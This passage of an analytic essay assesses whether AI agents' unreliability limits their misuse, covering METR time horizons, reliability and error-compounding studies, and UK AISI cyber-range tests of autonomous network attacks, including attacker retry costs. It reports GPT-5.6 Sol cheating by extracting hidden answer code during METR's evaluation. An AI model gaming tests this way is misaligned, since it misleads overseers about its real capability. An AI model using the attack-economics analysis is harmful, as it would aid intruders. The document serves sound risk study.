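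In the nine attack scenarios that Murray and colleagues modelled, AI raised risk through both quantity and quality, and none of the four factors was the main driver in every scenario. They advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The nine experts who made estimates for one scenario disagreed far more about quantities, including the number of attempts, than about chances of success. Some of this difference is inevitable, since a probability cannot exceed one. Still, the argument that attackers can make up for failures by trying many times depends on the number of attempts, which is one of the numbers experts find hardest to estimate.

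Making many attempts is also a slow way to cause a catastrophe as OpenAI defines it. At $1 million of damage per success, attackers would need 200,000 successes to cause $200 billion of damage, which means four million attempts at a 5% success rate. The exception is when the targets have something in common, such as software that thousands of organisations depend on. The outcomes of attacks on those organisations are then no longer independent. An agent that cannot break the software fails against all of them, while one that can might reach many before anyone repairs it. Success is therefore less likely than the last column of the table suggests, but potentially far more damaging.

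### Projects that allow few attempts

A digital attack on many poorly monitored targets comes close to meeting all four conditions, while a physical project that consumes materials and takes months may meet none.

Suppose each attempt takes six months and a group can obtain materials for only two attempts. At a success rate of 5% per attempt, it has just under a 10% chance of succeeding. Fifty consecutive attempts would take 25 years. Each new purchase gives a supplier or the police another chance to notice. An early mistake may not show until months later, when the materials are gone. If the first attempt failed because the group misunderstood something, the second may well fail for the same reason.

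Cheaper computing would barely change this group's chance of success. A higher success rate per attempt would change it a lot, because at 50% per attempt the group would have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once in two attempts. The sceptic's argument is therefore much stronger for physical projects, at least where an agent's mistake would ruin the whole attempt.

How much retries help depends on more than whether the work is digital or physical. A physical project includes planning and analysis, which an agent can repeat as often as its user likes, but a faulty plan may look as good as a sound one until somebody tries it. A digital attack on a single well-defended system, such as the controls of a power grid, is similar to a physical project in that there is only one target, every failure may be recorded, and the attacker may not get a second chance. Attacks that could cause catastrophic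 damage are more likely to be of this kind than ordinary computer crime is, so retries probably help ordinary criminals more than they help someone trying to cause a catastrophe.

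## How long a task agents can finish

An attacker who can make only two attempts needs an agent that is likely to finish the job in one. That likelihood depends heavily on the length of the job, and METR's time horizons are the best-known measurements of this. The rapid growth of these horizons is also the main evidence for the argument that unreliability is a temporary limit.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

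METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete the task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. One very slow worker raises this less than it would raise an ordinary average. If nobody has produced a usable time, METR uses an estimate. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus describes one of the longer tasks, writing software that matches incoming payments and avoids duplicates across time zones and currencies. The instructions are 3,000 words long, and the human time in METR's data is 23 hours 37 minutes.

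According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent then gets six independent runs at every task, with a limit on time and computing. A program marks each run as a success or a failure, and staff check suspicious runs for cheating. METR fits its log-logistic curve to the results. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

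The slope of the curve determines how far the 80% horizon falls below the 50% horizon. If h is the 50% horizon and β the slope, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). This is a quarter of the 50% horizon when the slope is 1, and a tenth when the slope is 0.6.

An agent's chance of success varies widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, which was close to GPT-5's estimated horizon at the time, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

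### The results up to November 2026

These are METR's 50% horizons for four leading models, with the month in which METR first reported a result for each.

| Model | First result | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
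| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | no reliable upper limit |

The figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 date from January 2026, when METR (2026) re-estimated them on a larger suite of 228 tasks. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so both figures are probably somewhat too high. The 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6 includes the correction.

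*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 and quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". To find the task length at which an agent's success rate falls to half, METR needs tasks that the agent mostly fails, but Claude Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest in the suite. Only 31 tasks were estimated to take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those, so a few tasks can change the result a lot. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the suite, the model's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because the model had done very well on a handful of public machine-learning tasks.

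By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks, so the "at least 16 hours" figure for Claude Mythos Preview reflects the limits of the test as much as the limits of the model.

Cheating made the next result even harder to interpret. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. In one task, the agent extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

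It is unclear which count suits the question of misuse. An attacker does not mind if an agent breaks rules, and finding a way into a protected file is a useful skill for an intruder. But an agent that games a test has not done the work the test was meant to measure, and an attacker may need that work done.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, gives new METR results for public models. The updated suite includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. If that is a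 50% horizon, like METR's headline figures, it is more than three times the figure for Claude Opus 4.6 nine months earlier.

### How fast horizons are growing

Estimates of the doubling time range from about three months to seven, mostly because they cover different periods.

| Doubling time | Data behind it |
|---|---|
| 196 days (about 7 months) | Leading models since 2019 |
| 131 days (about 4 months) | Models since 2023, on the suite of January 2026 |
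| 89 days (about 3 months) | Models since 2024, on the same suite |
| 3.6 months | METR's update of November 2026, as Faisal reports it |

The seven-month figure comes from METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which noted that growth might have sped up since 2024. The paper attributed the longer horizons mainly to agents becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, the two abilities the sceptic says they lack.

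The doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. For models since 2023, METR's older suite gave 165 days instead of 131. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tried several ways of handling the human times, and all of them changed the doubling time by less than 10%. However, a plausible systematic error in the human times could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The trend is therefore better established than any single model's horizon.

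Doubling the length of task agents can finish may not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people about 30 minutes are barely harder for AI models than tasks that take about 2 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models crossed much of the 2-to-30-minute range during 2024, which may have made growth in task length since then look faster than the underlying improvement.

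*METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary on the January results, put the doubling time for 2024 and 2025 at about 3.5 months but expected slower growth in 2026 or 2027. Its reasoning was that developers had been rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, and could not keep doing so once this took up a large share of their computing budgets. The November reports put the doubling time at 3.6 months, so there is little sign of a slowdown so far.

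These differences matter for long projects. A 40-hour horizon would have to double about 3.6 times to reach 480 hours, the length of the project in the earlier example. That would take 13 months at the November rate and 25 months at the old one. Even then, the agent would have only a 50% chance of finishing a typical software task of that length.

Forecasts have tended to move earlier. METR originally extrapolated that agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030. That is only about two doublings from 40 hours in late 2026, so even at the seven-month rate agents would reach it around the start of 2028. In *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, a METR researcher guessed that the horizon on METR's kind of software task would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026. The working week that Faisal reports is less than half of that. Longer-range forecasts depend heavily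 on whether each doubling is easier than the last. METR notes that in one well-known forecasting model, changing this assumption moves the forecast for a fully automated programmer from 2028 to 2050.

### Success half the time, or four times in five

The same agent can seem far more or less capable depending on the success rate used to measure it. Ord gives METR's task lengths for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, as 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a series of forum posts, records 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80% for GPT-5 on METR's older suite. METR's March analysis implies about 1 hour 10 minutes at 80% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 12 hours at 50%.

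People who think agents already matter for misuse tend to cite the 50% horizon, which makes sense for an attacker who can discard failures. Sceptics have good reason to prefer the 80% horizon, because a project with many stages needs every stage to work. If nobody catches and retries failures, Claude Opus 4.6 would complete ten stages at its 80% horizon (1 hour 10 minutes each) about 11% of the time, and ten at its 50% horizon (12 hours each) about once in 1,000 tries. The right horizon for an attacker depends on whether they can notice a failure and try again.

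The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons also seems to have widened, from a factor of four for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to about ten for Claude Opus 4.6. In the year between these models, the 50% horizon grew twelvefold and the 80% horizon less than fivefold. This would support the sceptic, because it suggests that the length of tasks agents can sometimes finish has grown faster than the length they can finish dependably.

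But part of the widening may come from the curve. It has only two adjustable numbers, so the 80% horizon isn't fully independent of the 50% horizon, and failures on very easy tasks raise the 50% horizon while lowering the 80% horizon. When METR excluded those failures, Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. Other reasonable curves raised recent models' 80% horizons by as much as 100% and lowered their 50% horizons by as much as 35%. The two suites also differ, so the comparison over time is rough.

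Marcus praises the care that went into METR's tasks but calls the premise flawed, because METR measures difficulty by how long humans take and rates a system by the tasks it gets right only half the time. The objection to the 50% bar is reasonable for ordinary work, and METR agrees in its note on the limitations of horizons that some jobs are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. The objection carries less weight for misuse, where the bar is too strict for an attacker who can retry easily without being noticed, though much too lenient for one who gets a single attempt. METR cannot yet supply the figure that would matter for a single attempt. It estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no faulty ones.

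Marcus's doubt about human time is harder to answer. A METR note reports that when OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price, which should reflect the hours it takes, did not predict whether a model would succeed. The note describes this result as still unexplained.

### Clean tests and messy work

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work because a program has to be able to score the result. Witkin also points out in *Against the METR graph* that none of them involves other agents, and that few penalize mistakes or require careful use of a scarce resource. METR disclosed these differences itself. They matter more for misuse than for office work, because an intruder faces a defender who may respond, and one mistake can end the attempt.

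In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares the tests with records of how OpenAI and Google use agents in their own research. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already partly allows for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's results to the newest models would put the task length for 80% success at nearly nine hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure. Naam initially saw no growth in OpenAI's figures for January to July 2026. With data up to October, he finds some growth, but far less than the forecasts implied.

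Some of the gap comes from how people estimate task length. METR's human workers are new to each task, and Naam notes that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. A task that METR rates at an hour could then be a six-minute task by an OpenAI researcher's estimate. This would explain a factor of ten in the 33-fold gap, leaving a factor of about three.

OpenAI's results on longer tasks are more direct evidence against the claim of little growth. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed without human intervention rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%.

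Both accounts can be true. Fitting METR's curve to those four percentages, with the middle of each range as the typical task length, gives a 50% horizon that rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 15 minutes in October. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to about 16. This estimate is rough because each curve is fitted to only two points. If October's 35% had been 33%, that month's 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes. But the calculation shows how agents can get much better at finishing long tasks some of the time while barely improving at finishing short ones almost every time. Such progress mainly helps attackers who can make repeated attempts.

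OpenAI's results also varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing software for running finished models. TechRadar reports that seemingly complete work could contain mistakes that took people considerable effort to correct.

### From software tasks to a harmful project lasting months

An agent may not need a three-month horizon to finish a project that takes people three months. METR counts something as one long task only if it cannot easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If a harmful project consists largely of separate pieces that each take a few days, an agent with a one-week horizon could do much of the work. But a project is much closer to a single long task if every repair exposes a new problem that only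 someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

Dividing the project up and choosing what to try next takes judgement, and agents were weak at this in METR's newest tests. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. A skilled group could supply this judgement itself, but a novice might not be able to, even with an agent that could complete every piece of the project.

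Software horizons are also a poor guide to other kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined areas such as self-driving and using ordinary computer programs. It found similar exponential growth in other areas but very different horizons. Horizons for using a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. The difference can be just as large for physical work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two hours on METR's software tasks and about two minutes at making coffee in the real world. A long software horizon is therefore relevant evidence about the digital parts of a harmful project, especially those where a program can check the result, but weak evidence about laboratory work or handling materials.

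Human workers on METR's tasks start without knowing the system, so their times are a worse guide to how long an experienced employee would take, but perhaps a better guide to how long an intruder would take in an unfamiliar network. Unlike METR's workers, though, an intruder has to avoid detection. METR's tasks also involve no exchanges with other people, so METR leaves open whether an agent with a three-year horizon could replace a person who still had a manager's feedback, or could do the whole job alone.

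## Experiments on consistency, recovery and coherence

The sceptic's argument is about what happens during a run, but time horizons are based only on whether agents finish their tasks. The most direct evidence therefore comes from experiments that repeat runs, plant errors in them or examine their records afterwards.

### Whether success repeats

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, took their idea of reliability from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where a rare failure can kill people. They divide it into four dimensions:

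- consistency: whether repeated runs of a task give the same result, by similar steps and at similar cost;
- robustness: whether the agent copes with a failing tool, a changed data format or a reworded instruction;
- predictability: whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results;
- safety: how often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm follows.

The researchers tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 general-assistant tasks, such as finding facts on the web and working with files, and each of 26 simulated airline customer-service requests. They also reworded every instruction in five ways and made tools fail at random.

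Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but the overall reliability score, an average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only a little. It improved moderately on the customer-service requests and barely on the general tasks. Agents often failed to repeat a success, even though the researchers had turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's output wherever the developer allowed it. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

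Sceptics can fairly cite this result, but it comes partly from how the researchers define consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, its score for consistent outcomes is (2p − 1)². Over five runs, an agent scores 1 if it succeeds every time, 0.36 if it succeeds four times and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. But it also scores 1 if it fails every time. The formula separates reliability from ability, as Rabanser and colleagues intended, but an agent that improves from never completing a task to completing it four times in five loses almost two-thirds of its score. Both an employer and an attacker who can retry would prefer the improved agent.

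Predictability may matter more than consistency to an attacker, who has to pick out the successful attempt from many. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. Recent models' average confidence is much closer to their actual success rate than older models' was. But an agent that succeeds 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence doesn't show which attempts worked. Recent models have become better at telling their successes from their failures on the customer-service requests. They have not improved at this on the general tasks, where some of the newest models do worse than older ones.

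Princeton's *Key Findings*, a summary of the results, suggests that developers have deliberately worked on making agents' confidence accurate and getting them to obey rules, but have not yet focused on making them consistent or better at recognizing failure. If so, these weaknesses may shrink once developers try to fix them.

The best models of late 2026 still do not reliably repeat their successes. *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, a UA.News article relaying a TechCrunch report, describes ShellBench, a test of personal errands involving emails, calendars, receipts and phishing attempts. Even the top scorer, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

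An inconsistent agent may fail mostly on particular tasks rather than at random. Khanal and colleagues cite an earlier customer-service test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts, but succeeded in all eight attempts on the same request only 25% of the time. If the attempts had been independent and every request equally hard, it would have succeeded all eight times only about 2% of the time. The agent evidently handled some requests dependably and rarely succeeded at others.

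In a preprint, *The Reliability Gap* (2026), Merlet Echavarría found a similar pattern on METR's longer tasks. Zhao reports that the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding in four out of four runs is, on average, about 2.3 times shorter than its ordinary 50% horizon. At that ratio, an agent with a 12-hour horizon would have an even chance of four straight successes on a task of about five hours. Under Zhao's model, a constant risk of failure throughout each task would make that length four times shorter than the horizon, or three hours for this agent. If the agent always solved some tasks and never solved the rest, the length would not shrink.

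This reduction is much smaller than the roughly tenfold gap between Claude Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons, which reflects how much tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. An agent that has completed a task once is fairly likely to complete it again. The 80% horizon can therefore underestimate an agent's reliability on a stage that somebody has already seen it finish.

Khanal and colleagues tested how agents' results change with task length. They collected 23,392 runs of ten open-weight models on 396 tasks, which ranged from less than five minutes of human work to more than two hours. They divided each task into three to six weighted subtasks to give partial credit. In software engineering, the average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest. In document processing, it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. A document that takes a person hours to read may take an agent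 only a few steps, so human time predicts agent failure better in some domains than in others.

The stronger models' success rates also varied more from task to task when the tasks were long. Their variance was at least 2.37 times as high on long tasks as on short ones, while for middling models the ratio was at most 1.26. Khanal and colleagues interpret the larger increase as a sign of ability, since a model that fails nearly every long task has very little variance. Similarly, a weak agent can look consistent on Rabanser and colleagues' score because it always fails.

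### Errors that lead to more errors

In the simplest model of compounding errors, each step has the same risk of error, whatever came before it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that requires no planning. They gave a model a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right amount, even if the total was already wrong, so one mistake did not automatically make later turns count as wrong.

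Accuracy on each turn fell as the task went on. All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but the best model in this experiment, the open-weight Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. With a steady accuracy of 99%, it would have had a 50% chance of completing about 69 turns.

The researchers considered two explanations. Accuracy might have fallen because the conversation was getting longer, and models use long texts less well than short ones, or because the models were influenced by their own earlier mistakes. To separate these effects, the researchers wrote artificial conversation histories and varied the share of wrong answers. With an error-free history, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start, though it hardly fell for the largest models. As the share of errors rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell further,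 even for the largest models.

Sinha and colleagues call this effect *self-conditioning*. A language model learns to continue text in the most likely way, and a likely continuation of a series of wrong sums is another wrong sum. The effect also appeared in three more realistic agent tests, so it is not limited to arithmetic.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did not show this effect. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. This may be because their training rewards correct answers more than plausible continuations, or because they do not see their earlier reasoning and so start afresh each turn.

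Reasoning also greatly increased the number of additions a model could do in a single turn. With at least 80% accuracy, GPT-5 could complete up to 2,176 additions, Claude Sonnet 4 up to 432, Grok 4 up to 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 120. Large models that answered without written reasoning could not get beyond six.

These results weaken the sceptic's case. Self-conditioning was a well-supported reason to expect errors to compound faster than the simple formula predicts, and in these tests reasoning removed the effect. But the planted errors were wrong sums that existed only in the conversation. An agent that deletes a file or renames its own account changes the environment it has to work in, and taking a fresh look at the problem does not undo that. Zhao found signs of a rising risk within tasks for five leading models, including o3 and GPT-5, which are both reasoning models. If that rise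 is real, self-conditioning is probably not the main cause.

### Noticing and repairing mistakes

In *The Horizon Gap*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on agents that carry out long tasks and found that failures cluster within a run instead of being equally likely at every step. In one study they describe, the records of coding agents showed measurable signs of strain before the run failed. In another, capable agents found the part of a program that needed changing but went wrong while working on it. Chen and colleagues conclude that the independence of errors is a useful starting assumption but not an established law.

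If warning signs precede a failure, someone can stop the run early and start again. The signs are in the agent's own record, which its operator can read but the victim of an attack usually cannot. An AI company that runs the model on its own servers may also be able to see them. The agent itself is a poor judge of them. Wang and colleagues found failed runs in which agents ignored evidence of their errors.

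Asking a model to review its own reasoning without outside feedback does not reliably improve it and sometimes makes it worse, according to a well-known finding cited by Chen and colleagues. They also describe a comparison of three models in which the weakest, GPT-3.5, answered 66% of questions correctly and repaired 26.8% of its errors, while the strongest answered 94% correctly but repaired only 16.7%. The proposed explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, which are harder for them to correct on their own.

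The strongest model was still far more reliable. Assuming neither model introduced errors into correct answers during its review, about 25% of GPT-3.5's final answers contained errors, compared with 5% of the strongest model's. An agent can therefore become more reliable while getting worse at recovering from its errors.

Models do better when the check does not depend on a single model's opinion of its own work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) applied this idea to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each agent in the system handled one move. Agents voted on every move until one answer led by a set number of votes, and the system discarded any response that showed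 signs of being unreliable. It completed more than a million moves without an error.

An example shows why voting is so powerful here. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time, independently of the others, and that all the wrong votes agree. If an answer needs a lead of m votes to win, the chance that the wrong answer wins is

1 / (1 + 99^m).

With a lead of three votes, the system makes about one error per million moves and has a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle. A lead of four raises that chance to 99%. Each extra vote of lead cuts the error rate about a hundredfold but requires only about one more vote per move. Without voting, the chance of a perfect run would be less than 1 in 10^4,500.

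The Towers of Hanoi is unusually easy to split in this way. A new agent can work out the next move from the positions of the disks and the standard method, so it needs no memory of the previous half-million moves. Each position has a single best next move, which makes votes easy to compare. The player can see the whole puzzle and has no opponent, and the vote takes place before the move takes effect. As Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge, the best method is already known, and an ordinary computer program could solve the puzzle.

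Few of these conditions hold when an agent writes a large program or moves through an unfamiliar network. Several different next steps may be reasonable, so disagreement doesn't reveal which one is wrong. The right choice may depend on something that happened hours earlier, and nobody can list all the steps in advance. Voting also makes errors more likely when most voters share a misconception. If each vote on a difficult step is right only 40% of the time, accepting the first answer to lead by four votes gives the right answer about 16% of the time.

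The size of the pieces being voted on also matters, because voting helps most when it catches an error before later work depends on it. When Sinha and colleagues took majority votes on whole answers in the running-total task, models could complete only slightly longer tasks.

### Keeping hold of a goal

An agent can get most of its steps right and still lose track of their purpose. In Vending-Bench, a test that Backlund and Petersson published in February 2025, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. A run can exceed 20 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. According to Chen and colleagues, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model went off course in some runs and rarely recovered. These failures showed no clear connection to when the model's context window, the amount of text it can consider at once, filled up, so a larger window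 alone would probably not prevent them. The results come from models of early 2025 and are a poor guide to how often current models fail in this way.

Khanal and colleagues counted a meltdown when the variety of tools an agent used rose suddenly over a few consecutive calls. The strongest of their ten models had the highest rates, up to 19% of runs, which the researchers attribute to more ambitious plans. The 19% could be too low or too high, because the measure would miss an agent that repeats the same call forever and might count a busy stretch of useful work as a meltdown.

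An experiment with newer models suggests that agents can also persist with a goal while pursuing it badly. The Russian news report *ИИ-агенты 15 дней добивались возврата $465 за билет* (2026) describes six agents that tried and failed to recover £350 for a cancelled train journey after the deadline for claims had passed. An AI model wrote the replies from companies and officials, and no real person received a message. Muse Spark 1.3 kept going for all 12 weeks of the experiment and sent 54 of its 69 messages to the bank. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 days, 50 of them to the office of a member of parliament.

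The failure is weak evidence about ability because each model had only one run, the claim was already late, and the test software kept prompting agents to continue. Still, remembering a goal for weeks is of limited use if the agent keeps repeating an approach that doesn't work. An agent that sends 187 messages would also be a liability in a project that depends on secrecy.

Long projects also require an agent to keep up with changing facts. Chen and colleagues describe a test in which some facts changed along the way, and seven memory systems answered only 27.9% of questions correctly on average. Agents can also lose information through summaries. When the record of a long run no longer fits in the context window, the agent's software may condense it and drop rules from the start of the run that have not come up since. The missing rule might be a developer's safety limit or an attacker's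 instruction to avoid attention.

### What scaffolding can repair

A model's *scaffolding* is the software around it that runs the agent's loop, provides the tools, stores notes and controls when to retry. Anyone with a model can change its scaffolding without retraining the model, so a weakness that better scaffolding removes is unlikely to hold attackers back for long.

Scaffolding can make a large difference to an agent's performance. In ShellBench, Meta's Muse Wonder Full scored 56% with the Pi scaffolding but 38.1% with Claude Code. GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with Pi but lost to it with Claude Code. UA.News reports that the choice of model generally mattered more than the scaffolding, but the scaffolding mattered more for stronger models.

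The most successful fixes stop one bad step from affecting the next. Sinha and colleagues reduced self-conditioning in non-reasoning models by removing the earlier conversation. Telling the models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. Chen and colleagues describe a planning method that gives each part of a task its own limited record, so a mistake in one part is less likely to affect unrelated decisions. Step-by-step voting can remove nearly all errors if the steps are small and have clear answers.

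Extra scaffolding can also worsen performance. Khanal and colleagues ran all ten models with and without added memory of earlier events, and on long tasks the memory either made no difference or lowered the score. Chen and colleagues report that dividing a task more elaborately can fail because the instructions for each piece may no longer match what the work requires.

Other weaknesses have proved harder to repair. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, agents coped well with broken tools, but many still did worse when somebody merely reworded the instructions. Rerunning an agent also does not show which run succeeded or fix a faulty plan.

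Chen and colleagues found no controlled comparison that settles how much of an agent's performance comes from the model and how much from the scaffolding. They consider this the most important unanswered measurement question in the field. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, used only one scaffold for each set of tasks. A model that scored low in such a test might perform better for an attacker with a better scaffold.

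## Tests of autonomous cyberattacks

Most of the experiments on consistency and recovery used harmless tasks involving refunds, arithmetic and vending machines. Cybersecurity allows a more direct test, because researchers can let an agent attack a simulated computer network, known as a cyber range, without hurting anyone. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, has published results for more than a dozen models on cyber ranges.

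### A corporate network in 32 steps

AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network, with about 20 machines in four separate sections. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network and has to take control of all of it. The machines have deliberate weaknesses, arranged in a chain of 32 steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the chain. An earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, estimated 14 hours.

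A run ends when the agent finishes or uses up its token budget, usually 100 million. AISI counts how many steps the agent completed. This count overstates how much of the job an agent has done when it stops partway, because later steps take more work. They require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The best run in the earlier paper completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but those steps covered only about 6 of the 14 hours of expert work (43%).

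| Model | Tokens per run | Average steps (of 32) | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | none |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 100 million | 16 | none |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off, and required no technical skill from the operator. The larger budget probably helped because an agent on this range can recover from mistakes. If it tries something useless, it loses tokens but can go back and try something else, and more tokens allow more attempts. The simple formula for compounding errors, which assumes that one wrong step ruins the task, therefore describes this test poorly.

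AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer that runs physical machinery. The most recent models in the earlier paper averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps. Claude Mythos Preview also failed to complete the range in April, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computing section, so its failure showed little about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

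It is often unclear why an agent stalls. AISI's July 2026 comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, notes that a model may lack the hacking skill for a particular step, or may be unable to keep planning and acting over a long run. The sceptic's argument is about the second problem. If the agent lacks a skill, better recovery, better coherence and repeated attempts would not get it past that step.

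### Three complete runs in ten

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, one more than Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* had reported earlier.

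A sceptic can reasonably read a success rate of 3 in 10 as failure. The agent started inside a deliberately vulnerable network, nobody tried to stop it, and it still failed most of the time. This result is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' February 2026 finding that AI systems cannot "reliably" carry out long attack sequences.

An attacker who can start again after a failure would probably succeed with the same agent. If attempts are independent, a 30% success rate gives an 83% chance of at least one success in five attempts. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run with Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85. At that price and success rate, each success would cost about $283 on average, far less than 20 hours of an expert's time, although Mythos Preview may well cost more to run.

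The two readings rest on different assumptions about what happens after a failed run. AISI can reset the range, so a failure wastes only the tokens used. On a real network, if half of failures alerted the defender and ended the campaign, the chance of eventual success would not exceed 46%, however many attempts the attacker could afford. If every failure did so, the chance would be 30%.

Ten runs are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, so the rise from three successes to six could be chance. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, is better evidence of improvement.

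TechInformed reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3 also completed the range, averaging 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model in June, and 28.5 for the leading US models. AISI estimated in July that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. A full-length run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one run with Opus 4.6. Repeated runs help only if the model can sometimes finish, and DeepSeek V4-Pro made less progress on the range than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model released seven months earlier.

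### Cyber tasks at 80% success

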